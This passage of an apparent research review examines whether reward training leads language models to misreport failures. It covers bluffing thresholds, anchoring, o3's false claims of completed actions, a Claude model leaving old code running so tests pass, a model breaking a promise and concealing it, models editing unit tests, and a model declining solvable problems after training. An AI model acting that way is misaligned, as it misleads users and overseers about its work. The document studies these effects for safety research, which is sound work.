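Training runs with long identical histories could still diverge in how often they disclosed failures. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150, including the model and the training software's internal values. They restored it ten times and changed only the randomness in later rollouts. By step 300, the ten continuations disclosed between 11% and 88% of their failures. This was the most extreme of eight such tests, four of which measured how often a neutral sentence appeared, rather than an admission. In the median test, the standard deviation across continuations was 10 percentage points.

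Even rounding errors can change how often a trained model discloses failure. Six runs used the same random seed and differed only in how the computer divided each batch of 32 rollouts for processing, which affects the last digits of its calculations. They ended with disclosure rates between 18.6% and 84.8%. Repeating a run without any change reproduced its result exactly. A developer who trains a model once and finds that it has stopped admitting failure therefore can't conclude that the reward caused the change, because the same reward might have produced the opposite result on different hardware.

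To test whether something specific to admitting failure makes it fragile, the researchers taught a model to write "Thanks for the question" in half of its training examples, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded. After reinforcement learning, the frequency of this phrase ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs. They then taught another model to use the phrase whenever the prompt ended with "Marker: A" and to omit it after "Marker: B". At step 300, the model followed this rule perfectly in 19 of 20 runs and almost perfectly in the other, although the reward still did not depend on the phrase.

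Feng and colleagues conclude that behaviour varies most when training doesn't clearly specify when it should occur. The markers made the rule explicit, whereas a model that has failed at a puzzle must detect the failure before reporting it. But clarity can't be the whole explanation, because results also differed between two irrelevant sentences that had the same connection to failure. When models were trained to end failed attempts with a sentence about a copper kettle, it appeared in 59% to 94% of failures. When they were trained to use the opening of "Roses are red" instead, the range was 10% to 91%. This wide range shows that even a phrase that isn't an admission can appear inconsistently.

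Formatting also affected how often the model admitted failure. The warm start had taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin its failure report in a new paragraph. When the researchers stopped failed attempts at the point where a report could begin and inserted a paragraph break, the average admission rate in the main setup rose from 71% to 83%. Restarting the model there without a break accounted for 5 of those 12 percentage points. Adding a message that a verifier had found the answer wrong produced no clear further increase, but supplying the first two words of the report did. In this setup, a model could have evidence that it had failed and still not start reporting it.

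### Testing the credit directly

Feng and colleagues also used the experiment to test the credit calculation directly. They examined 517 groups of rollouts that mixed successes and failures and in which reporting received credit. In all 517, the credit counted against reporting a failure, as it must by the same arithmetic as in the eight refund rollouts.

They then shielded the report, so that the puzzle's result neither rewarded nor penalized its words. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding raised disclosure in every pair, by 19 points on average. Larger experiments didn't confirm this effect, which would have been good evidence that outcome reward suppresses honest reports. On Countdown, disclosure rose by an average of 5.2 points in 15 new pairs and 4.5 points in another 20. On shortest paths, it fell by an average of 0.6 points in 20 pairs. None of these changes differs reliably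 from zero, although the larger Countdown experiment is still compatible with an increase of up to about 15 points.

Shielding also didn't reliably make the runs more alike. In 20 more pairs, the researchers removed the negative credit for failed attempts. Disclosure still varied about as much from run to run, and the solve rate fell by about 6 points. So the penalty does exist in the calculation, but it explains little of what happened to the reports. We would expect this if reporting after a failure is mostly a separate choice for the model, for which the penalties cancel on average.

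In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiments, then, outcome reward did nothing to keep models reporting their failures, but it didn't reliably make them report fewer. This may not reassure someone who has to rely on the resulting model, because a company usually deploys only one, and it could be the one that admits a quarter of its failures.

### Holding a model to its starting behaviour

If training leaves a habit unprotected, one remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. Feng and colleagues call their version reference anchoring. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. For every word (strictly, every token) in a failed but properly formatted attempt, they compare the probability that each model gives it. If $r$ is the logarithm of the frozen model's probability divided by the current model's, the penalty is proportional to

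$$e^{r}-r-1$$

This expression is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge in either direction. If the current model gives a word half its original probability, it equals about 0.31. Solved puzzles carry no penalty, so the model is still free to learn better solutions when it finds them. Nobody has to define an honest report or decide whether a particular one is true.

In 20 anchored runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of disclosure fell from 18.9 to 8.9 points, and the solve rate fell by 6 points. Part of the improvement in consistency came from slower learning, since runs also differ less earlier in training. But the anchored runs still had a 36% lower standard deviation than unanchored runs that had reached about the same solve rate. On shortest paths, anchoring reduced the variation by about 70% and the solve rate by about 8 points.

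In the smaller model, anchoring made the runs more like the starting model and therefore more like one another, but it didn't reduce false claims of success. These averaged 18% of failures with or without anchoring.

The 7-billion-parameter model improved much more. Across 19 pairs of runs, anchoring cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures and silent endings from 21% to 2%. The solve rate rose by about 7 points, though Feng and colleagues don't take this as evidence that anchoring leaves performance unharmed in larger models. They describe anchoring at this size as mainly preserving the starting model's reporting habits, which implies that unanchored training had weakened those habits on average. It hadn't clearly done so in the smaller model. The effect varied considerably, and in some unanchored runs the 7-billion-parameter model still admitted most of its failures. But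 this is the best evidence in these experiments that outcome reward can lower disclosure overall, and it comes from one of the larger models tested.

The researchers also tried anchoring only the closing part of a failed attempt, which would presumably interfere less with learning the task, and anchoring only the 16 tokens around the point where a report begins. Neither detectably reduced the variation. Anchoring only the failed reasoning before the report worked about as well as anchoring the whole attempt, and lowered the solve rate about as much. The comparison is uneven because the closing part contained only 4% of the tokens and the reasoning contained 54%, so a stronger penalty on the report might have worked. Even so, whether a model admits failure seems to depend heavily on the reasoning that leads up to the report, which the model must also change to get better at the task.

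### When admissions disappear

Rewarding admissions of failure directly is the more obvious remedy, but it can fail if the model has already stopped making them. GRPO reinforces only text the model has produced, so if none of eight rollouts contains an admission, no admission can receive a positive advantage, however large the reward. In a small set of experiments on programming tasks, Feng and colleagues found that a direct reward could restore failure reports while the model still produced some. Once it had stopped, the reward alone yielded no reports that matched the real test results.

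Admissions of failure become hard to reinforce before they vanish completely. Arora and colleagues prove that under standard methods of this kind, the training signal for a task shrinks towards zero as the model puts nearly all its probability on one outcome. A model that admits one failure in a thousand would rarely produce an admission to reward. A developer who wants to reward honest reports therefore has reason to start while the model still makes them, or to use anchoring so that it keeps making them.

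Longer training might push runs towards both extremes. A run that drifts to zero disclosure will tend to stay there because the model no longer produces the alternative, and a run that reaches 100% should tend to stay there for the same reason. Feng and colleagues continued only a few runs past step 300, and the results were mixed. At step 600, disclosure ranged from 0% to 91.8% across five runs of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three runs of OLMo-2-7B ended at 87.3%, 0% and 55.5% after 1,200 steps.

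In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, disclosure fell to 3.9%, 0% and 0% by step 600. If each run were equally likely to drift to either extreme, all three would end near zero one time in eight, so this could be chance. It could also be a slow decline that 300 steps were too few to reveal. Some of the fall reflects a change of wording, since a broader search found admissions in 10% to 22% of failures in the same runs. In another model, trained for 1,200 steps, the original search found admissions in under 7% of failures, while broader searches found them in about 90%.

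All these models are small by current standards, and they worked on short puzzles and programming exercises. An agent that handles refunds acts over many steps, may not learn that an action failed, and writes its closing message for a customer. The main Countdown measure was based on admissions in the model's reasoning, so it doesn't directly show what a customer would read. Countdown also has an unusually reliable grader, which checks the arithmetic and never rewards a wrong answer, however confidently the model presents it.

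## What happens when the reward pays for a claim it cannot check

The Countdown grader checks every answer, but graders of code reviews, research summaries and much other agent work can't. Bottman and Oblomkov derived a rule for what GRPO does when a model can earn a reward for an unchecked claim, and tested it in dozens of training runs.

Bottman and Oblomkov's leading example is a task in which a model either calls a Python function correct, or calls it buggy and supplies an input on which it fails. The reward has to give some amount $b$ for "correct", because a working function has no failing input, and if "correct" earned nothing, a model would lose nothing by calling every function buggy. But a model that says "correct" about a buggy function also receives $b$. They call this false verdict a bluff. The honest alternative, which they call an attempt, is to say "buggy" and propose a failing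 input. An attempt earns $r$ if the function fails on that input and nothing otherwise.

### When a bluff earns more than an attempt

Suppose the model's attempts succeed with probability $p$, and GRPO samples $n$ answers about one buggy function, of which $k$ are bluffs. A bluff always earns $b$, while an attempt earns $pr$ on average. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives the expected advantages

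$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}\,(pr-b).$$

Whenever a group contains both kinds of answer, the sign depends only on whether $pr$ is larger than $b$, so the baseline rule is that honesty survives when $pr/b$ exceeds 1.

If $b=0.5$, $r=1$, and the model finds a working input 40% of the time, an attempt earns 0.4 on average, so $pr/b$ is 0.8. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.05 and each attempt −0.05, so training makes bluffing more common. If the payments stay the same but a more skilled model finds a working input 60% of the time, $pr/b$ is 1.2, the signs swap, and attempts become more common.

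In the 40% case, a developer watching the average reward would see nothing wrong, because the reward on buggy functions would rise from about 0.4 when the model mostly makes attempts to 0.5 when it only bluffs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives more general conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that observations from ordinary training are generally not enough to detect the errors a grader accepts. The paper's correction needs extra information from audits.

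Two other papers describe similar rules. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer. If wrong answers lose marks, guessing raises the expected score only above a certain level of confidence. The safe choice on that exam is to say "I don't know", but in the code task it is to make the unsupported claim, and an honest verdict is the riskier choice. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied graders that make random errors and found that GRPO learns the wrong behaviour once the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Bottman and Oblomkov's threshold follows the same logic, except that their reward accepts the false claim by design.

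### Why correct functions first make bluffing worse

Half the functions in the main code experiments were correct, and for those "correct" is the right verdict. Training rewards it, and this carries over to buggy functions, so false "correct" verdicts become more likely too. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term for this. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy functions when

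$$1+\kappa<\tilde{p}\cdot\frac{r}{b},\quad\text{where}\quad \kappa=\frac{c}{b}\cdot\frac{W_o}{W_t}\cdot s.$$

$W_t$ measures how unsettled the model's verdicts are on buggy functions, and $W_o$ measures the same for correct functions. Each is a sum of $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the probability that the model calls a particular function buggy. A function that the model calls buggy half the time adds 0.25, and one that always gets the same verdict adds nothing. The success rate $\tilde{p}$ is $p$ with the same weights applied. The coupling $s$ is the effect that an update on a correct function has on the verdict about a buggy one, relative to the effect of an update on another buggy function. On a correct function, $c$ is how much less reward the model gets for answering "buggy" than for answering "correct". In the code task $c$ equals $b$, so $\kappa$ is $s$ times $W_o/W_t$.

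The first of the two code models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, started with $s$ at 0.89 and $W_o/W_t$ at 1.04, which makes $\kappa$ about 0.92. The example with a 60% success rate has a ratio of 1.2, which is enough under the baseline rule but well short of 1.92, so a model like this one would bluff more at first.

The extra pull fades as the model learns to consistently call correct functions "correct". Once all eight answers about a correct function say "correct", they earn the same reward and the function no longer affects training. $W_o$ and $\kappa$ shrink towards zero, so the baseline comparison determines where the run ends, provided the model still makes some attempts.

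The Qwen model behaved this way at a ratio of 1.25. Before reinforcement learning, it called 66% of buggy functions buggy. This fell to 26% after 10 steps and 0% after 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. When the researchers removed the correct functions from training, there was no early fall, and the model called 92% of buggy functions buggy after 10 steps. But by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy. Including correct functions in training had pushed the model towards bluffing while keeping it from rejecting everything.

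### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the baseline rule in seven conditions. Four used Datalog, a simple logical language, in which the model had to say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It could support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a complete list of everything that does follow. A program can check both, but the researchers gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that it would stand in for the uncheckable "correct". Two of the four conditions began with a phase they call sharpening, which raised $p$ by rewarding only valid proofs and lists. Two more conditions used the code task. The last used school maths problems, with "I don't know" as the answer that earned a guaranteed reward.

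A run counted as surviving if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant test items at the end, and as collapsed if it did so on 20% or less. Of the ratios at which every run had the same outcome, the table gives those closest to the threshold.

| Condition | Starting $p$ | $pr/b$ at which all runs collapsed | $pr/b$ at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
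| The same, after sharpening | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after sharpening | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths, "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, even though the researchers measured $p$ before training and fitted nothing to the results. The code results support the rule less precisely than the Datalog results. At a ratio of 1.25, the two code models ended at 39% and 49%, which counts as undecided, and both were less honest than when they started. Most entries in the table also rest on only one or two runs.

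In the maths condition, the model gets a guaranteed reward for saying it doesn't know, and collapse means that it stops answering. When the penalty for wrong answers was four times the threshold value, the model ended both runs declining at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved eight times out of eight before training. The rule favours whichever answer earns a guaranteed reward, whether or not that answer is true.

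### The race below the threshold

Honesty survived in some runs that started below the threshold because $p$ changes during training. With $b=0.5$ and $r=1$, a model that succeeds 48% of the time starts at 0.96, just below the threshold, so bluffs spread at first. But the model can still improve through the attempts it makes, which leads to what Bottman and Oblomkov call a race. If its success rate passes 50% while attempts are still common, they begin to earn more than bluffs and honesty recovers. If bluffs crowd out the attempts first, GRPO has none left to reinforce.

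To isolate the effect of practice, they compared the normal reward with a lottery. The lottery rewarded "underivable" at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, regardless of whether the model's supporting list was valid. Both rewards had the same expected value at the start, but under the lottery, better attempts did not increase the reward.

On the two-level Datalog task, four pairs of runs were trained at a ratio of 0.95. In all four runs with the real checker, honesty fell to lows between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which put the ratio above 1. All four lottery runs ended at 1% honesty or lower. Across all nine pairs below the threshold, honesty survived in five of the checked runs and collapsed in two, with two undecided. It collapsed in every lottery run.

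The success rate could also have risen because the models attempted only easy problems. To test this, the researchers compared attempts late in training with the starting model's results on the same problems. About 11 points of the 12-point rise in success came from improvement, and about 1 came from the choice of problems.

Before running the three-level task at a ratio of 0.92, they also recorded predictions from a mathematical model of the race. The model gave each checked run at most a 13% chance of surviving 160 steps and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, though they ended at 20% to 47% honest, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery runs. Practice can evidently rescue honesty only within a narrow range of ratios, which their model puts at roughly 0.92 to 0.95 on the two-level task.

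### Paying too much, and when to pay less

Setting $r$ very high as a precaution can make a model call correct functions buggy. The two verdicts are coupled, so a strong enough push towards "buggy" on buggy functions also affects correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements on the starting models that this would begin at ratios of about 2.15 to 2.2. After training at a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised 79% and 78% of correct functions, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, so they called about half of all correct functions buggy. They also caught 93% and 87% of the buggy ones, so measuring only bug detection would make the training look successful.

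A related problem appears in code repair. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports that training rewarded only by unit tests reduced how often a 4-billion-parameter model left correct code alone, from 30.6% to 19.3%.

The race suggests that a developer could train with a high reward until the model's success rate has risen, then cut the reward to a level that would have been too low for the original model. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the two-level Datalog model at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, which raised $p$ from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut the reward to a level that gave a ratio of 1.06 for the improved model but would have given 0.95 for the original. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps and avoided the deep fall seen in models trained at that reward from the start.

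On the three-level task, the schedule changed the outcome. The researchers used sharpening as the generous phase, then switched to the same reward that had produced the 20% to 47% results. In three runs, the sharpened model never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. All three runs started from the same sharpened model, so they provide less evidence about how reliably the first phase works.

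### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that answers "derivable" to everything might have lost the ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe to the two-level Datalog model before reinforcement learning, and it was 99% accurate there. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to ten models that had collapsed.

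The probe still ranked a derivable problem above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time, although the models had almost entirely stopped making that distinction in their answers. But its scores for underivable problems had risen, so with its original cutoff it labelled between 55% and 98% of them derivable, much as the models' own answers did. The models still contained the information needed for an honest verdict, but training had changed how that information related to their answers. The researchers use the word "bluffing" for this reason. The result rules out the possibility that the models had simply lost the distinction, but a probe can't show that a model uses the information or intends to mislead anyone.

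Similar gaps occur without a reward for bluffing. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that choose an agent's next action, such as whether to stop or to buy a product. When the agent's log recorded a step as successful but the screen or page showed that it had failed, the models proceeded as if it had worked in 53% to 100% of cases. On phone tasks where the log always recorded success, the open models' own outputs separated real successes from failures with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61, while probes of their activations reached 0.74 to 0.79. In the other two settings the probes scored 1.00, but so did a classifier that saw only the text, so those scores are little evidence of hidden knowledge. The base model tested already favoured the log over the screen before any training to choose actions. A false report from a model that represents the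 truth is therefore weak evidence about which reward produced it.

### From verdicts to final reports

An agent that has failed a task faces a simpler choice than the code-checking model. Suppose a grader can't verify the work and gives 0.5 to a report that says "done" and 0 to one that admits failure. When the agent can't finish the task, GRPO will favour the false claim in any group that contains both reports, and any reward above zero for the claim would have the same effect. Training therefore pushes consistently toward the false claim, whereas the direct effects cancel on average when only the database determines the reward, because both reports then earn 0 after a failure.

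This is an inference from Bottman and Oblomkov's result, because their models judged functions and logic problems supplied to them and did not report on their own work. The prospect is worse for such reports. Finding bugs is a skill, so with practice a model's honest verdicts can come to earn more than dishonest ones, whereas an admission of failure earns nothing however capable the agent becomes. A better agent will fail fewer tasks, but on those it does fail, a false claim of success will still earn more.

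In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally analysed a similar case, in which an agent is trained on the preferences of people who see only part of what it does. In one of their examples, an agent installing software hides the error messages, and an optimistic evaluator prefers the clean-looking result. They prove that, under certain conditions, such training favours agents that make their performance look better than it is, take unnecessary trouble to make a good impression, or both. But their analysis assumes that the agent doesn't directly tell the evaluator how the work went, as it would in a final report.

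Bottman and Oblomkov also made bluffing safer than it usually is. Hidden tests could have exposed every buggy function in their code task, but they chose not to run them, so that each buggy function would stand in for a bug that real tests miss. Most graders check something. If a grader caught nine false reports in ten and gave them zero reward, a false "done" that gets 0.5 when undetected would average 0.05. That is still more than zero for admitting failure, but a small reward for admissions, or a penalty for the false claims the grader catches, would make admitting failure the better choice. Rewarding admissions could also teach a model to stop attempting the task. In a maze task, Arora and colleagues gave a model 1 for reaching the goal and 0.4 for retreating to a safe square, and within a few training steps it had stopped trying to reach the goal.

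Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 steps, and left out standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. They calculate that including it would lower the threshold on their two-level Datalog task from about 1 to 0.77, because the division gives extra weight to groups in which every attempt succeeded, but they did not test this prediction.

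Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in a larger model. In *Beyond the Verdict*, they trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge programs, 85% of which were faulty. When they rewarded only the right verdict, the reward rose, but accuracy on separate test programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the model's tool calls fell from about five per program to less than one. The grader had the right verdicts, so the model was guessing the likelier answer, not bluffing, but it had still stopped doing the work that would have supported its claim. They then cut the reward for a bare "unaccepted" verdict to 0.05 and gave 0.75 for an input that broke the program. With this reward, accuracy on their main benchmark rose from 71% to 87%.

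How far the inference applies to a real agent depends on what its grader accepts. Advani found that a confident closing could sway language-model judges, so those judges would reward some false reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a grader may rate a report that discloses partial coverage below one that claims to be complete. They also describe how an agent could learn to overclaim without making any false reports during training. If the training tasks are easy enough for the agent to finish every time, a reward for finishing and a reward for claiming to have finished produce identical behaviour. If a model had learned only to make the claim, this would first show after release, on work that took a lot of effort to complete.

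## Whether training caused the overclaiming seen in deployed models

The experiments on Countdown and code verdicts show what a reward can do to small models over a few hundred training steps, but not whether training had the same effect on commercial models, whose developers rarely publish the rewards they use. One of the better-documented cases is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

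### What OpenAI said about o3

In April 2025, Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 had claimed to have taken actions it never took. That August, OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported finishing tasks it hadn't finished, and invented past experiences.

OpenAI measured how often o3 was deceptive on tasks it could not do as asked. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access, 47% of its responses were deceptive. The figure was 61% when OpenAI broke the browsing tool that o3 needed, and 87% when OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts. Deception was much rarer in ordinary use. A monitor that read o3's reasoning flagged about 4.8% of responses in a representative sample of real conversations, and some of those cases were minor.

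OpenAI explains such behaviour only in general terms. It says that models may learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning, because successful attempts earn a high reward, and that other cases may come from deceptive text in pretraining data. OpenAI doesn't identify a grader that o3 fooled or compare o3 with a copy trained under a different reward. The company knows how it trained o3, so its explanation deserves some weight, but the explanation only describes what can happen in training.

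When training o3's successor, OpenAI added tasks that the model could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Deception rates fell, but that doesn't show that training caused o3's deception. Rewarding admissions could also suppress false claims that a model had picked up from human writing, and the two models presumably differ in many other ways.

### Learning to look successful

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects, often as agents working without supervision. The models frequently stopped early and reported that they had finished. In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program running the old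 ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new code. In its report, the model described keeping the old code as a deliberate choice to preserve compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change, the model said it hadn't.

Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a learned tendency, across many kinds of task, to make work look successful even at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt suggests that it probably consists mostly of separate habits that scored well in training, with no single plan behind them. The main suspected cause is how developers grade work that is hard to check. If a model skips the part of a project most likely to fail visibly, and doesn't mention it, a grader may score the clean-looking result above an honest attempt with an obvious fault. The parts that Opus 4.5 skipped did tend to be difficult and hard for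 a program to check.

These are one experienced user's observations, and the essay presents its explanations as best guesses. The tasks with the most overselling were also larger, harder and less like ordinary programming than the tasks that went well. Any of those differences could have affected overselling more than how easily a grader could check the result.

Readers of Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disagreed about what kind of tendency this is. A commenter on the LessWrong copy suggested that current AIs do not actively model the training process and choose actions that would score well in it. Under the opposing view, everything Greenblatt describes is what one would expect from a model doing its best to produce whatever training would have rewarded. A model with separate habits and a model generally pursuing reward would write much the same final reports,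 so it takes an experiment to tell which explanation is right.

### A fooled grader or a missing case

Suppose an agent opens 300 of the 519 documents in a folder and reports that it reviewed them all. It might have learned to do this in training, by sometimes reading only part of a folder, claiming to have read everything, and getting full marks from a grader that saw only the report.

Alternatively, training may not have included tasks that the agent left unfinished, as Smyth and colleagues suggested. If the agent finished every folder it was given in training, its claim of a complete review was always true, and no grader made a mistake by accepting it. The agent then makes the same claim in deployment about a folder it hasn't finished. Greenblatt also mentions poor generalisation as an alternative explanation to bad grading.

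The explanations make different predictions about where overclaiming should occur:

| | Fooled grader | Missing case |
|---|---|---|
| False reports with high scores in the training records | Common | Rare or absent |
| Work on which the model overclaims most | Work that is hard to check | Work that is longer or more obstructed than in training, even if it is easy to check |
| Effect of showing the grader the full transcript, with the same tasks | Fewer false reports | Little change |
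| Effect of adding tasks the model can't finish, with the same grader | More false reports, since the grader will reward some of them | Fewer, if the grader rewards accurate reports |

The evidence from o3 is mixed. A fooled grader doesn't easily explain the 87% rate on chart questions with missing images, because a grader can easily tell that an image is missing. A training set in which every question came with its image would explain the rate better. Either explanation could fit the results on coding tasks with hidden obstacles. OpenAI's fix doesn't show which explanation is right, because it introduced impossible tasks and a reward for honest admissions at the same time.

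Greenblatt observed that overselling is worst on work that is hard to check, which supports the explanation that models learned to overclaim because it fooled the graders used in training. But OverclaimBench found high rates of overclaiming about which files an agent had opened, which a program can check from the transcript. This counts against the explanation only if the graders checked transcripts, and developers haven't published enough to show whether they did.

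The idea that models learn to fool graders predates agents of this kind. Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) cites this result in its survey of learned deception. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll questioned in 2026 whether the evidence for it is valid, so it is safer to treat the result as part of the idea's history than as settled support.

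### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It could connect the two explanations, because a model could learn this on tasks that graders scored without error and still overclaim later, wherever it predicted that a false report would score well.

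Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer intends, because a model that follows the grader then behaves exactly like one that follows the developer. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what a model believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and similar documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.

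The documents had to describe both parties' preferences. In early trials, they covered only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it. A model that then did what the grader wanted might have thought that its developer wanted the same thing.

The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In their main honesty test, the agent must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its coding task without breaking that promise.

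| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the model believes the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. In one late run, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if it gave up. It made the promise, used the tool anyway, and didn't tell the user, which is close to an omission in a final report. The gap also widened between the early and late versions in a second test, in which the agent faces penalties unless it falsifies figures in a regulatory report.

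Later versions might simply be better at absorbing the documents, which would make any belief affect them more. To check this, Højmark and colleagues used harmless coding habits, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. They invented conflicts over these habits between the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. For each conflict, they again trained two copies of the model, with the preferences swapped in the second. If a habit appears at rate $p$ in the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and at rate $q$ in the copy that believes the other party does, the gap is

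$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. The formula compares odds, so it still registers shifts from very high or very low starting rates. The average gap across 14 coding tests grew during training, although the growth was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, so it is unlikely that the gap grew because the model got better at absorbing documents in general.

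The experiment is weaker evidence that training made o3 dishonest more often. The early version must have already broken its promise well over 40% of the time before the researchers added any documents, because both sets of documents lowered its rate well below the starting level. Training clearly changed how much the behaviour depended on beliefs about the grader, but dishonesty was already common before most of that change. The researchers suspect that outcome reward is the main driver of reward-seeking, but they studied only one training run, so they could not compare it with a run that used a different reward. Most of their tasks were also short, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released had further training.

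Two other models allow something closer to a before-and-after comparison. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the unit tests and giving no feedback on method. Both learned to edit the tests. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to how the models wrote lists in Python, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss model and 86 in the retrained one. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Training on an outcome reward with a loophole evidently made both models more responsive to the grader's preferences, but this test did not measure whether they reported their work honestly.

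Several results count against the view that models don't yet take account of their training process. In tests designed to reveal reasoning about graders, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned about them explicitly in roughly 30% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easier to cheat on from those that were harder to cheat on, and did so increasingly over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This doesn't establish that the model's false reports have the same origin, but it makes it less plausible that they come from a purely accidental collection of habits.

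### Training that did not clearly increase lying

The clearest contrary result comes from KnownLieBench, a set of simulated customer-service cases introduced in the paper on knowledge-verified deception. In a typical case, a customer is owed a refund to their card, but the agent's private instructions say that paying cash will count against it. The instructions never mention lying. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question to check that it knows what the customer is owed, and they score only the cases where it does. This largely rules out ignorance as the reason for a false denial.

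The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with an outcome reward based only on the action that closed the case. Some runs rewarded the company's preferred outcome, such as store credit, and others rewarded the outcome the customer was owed. They used three methods: imitating the best-scoring dialogues, learning from pairs of better and worse dialogues (DPO), and GRPO. Before this training, the model lied in 51% of cases. The table shows the change in that rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

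| Method | Reward for the company's outcome | Reward for the outcome owed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best dialogues | +1 (−8 to +9) | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| DPO | 0 (−8 to +8) | −5 (−14 to +2) |
| GRPO | +2 (−6 to +10) | −2 (−10 to +6) |

Rewarding the company's outcome never produced a clear rise in lying, even though lies might have helped the agent achieve it. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove such training is harmless. They trained small add-on modules rather than the whole model, ran each configuration with only two random seeds, didn't tune the training settings, and ran GRPO for only 50 steps. The untrained model also reached the company's outcome in only 10% of its dialogues, compared with 49% for the outcome owed, so training had far fewer examples of the company's outcome to reinforce. Their trial with the larger Qwen3.5-27B showed similar trends but was too small to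 confirm anything.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also reports an experiment that rewarded lying itself, as identified by a language-model judge. Lying rose by 5 points with imitation and 8 points with DPO, but both intervals included zero. If a direct reward for lying had no clear effect under these conditions, the study was unlikely to detect a smaller, indirect effect of rewarding outcomes.

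The design also gave the model little need to lie. An agent could apparently close a case with store credit without first saying anything false, so the outcome reward depended little on what it said. In that respect, the result agrees with the Countdown experiments, where scoring only the task result had no reliable average effect on the smaller models' reports. It tells us much less about graders that reward a claim of success. The lies were also about what a customer was owed, while an overclaim is about the agent's own work.

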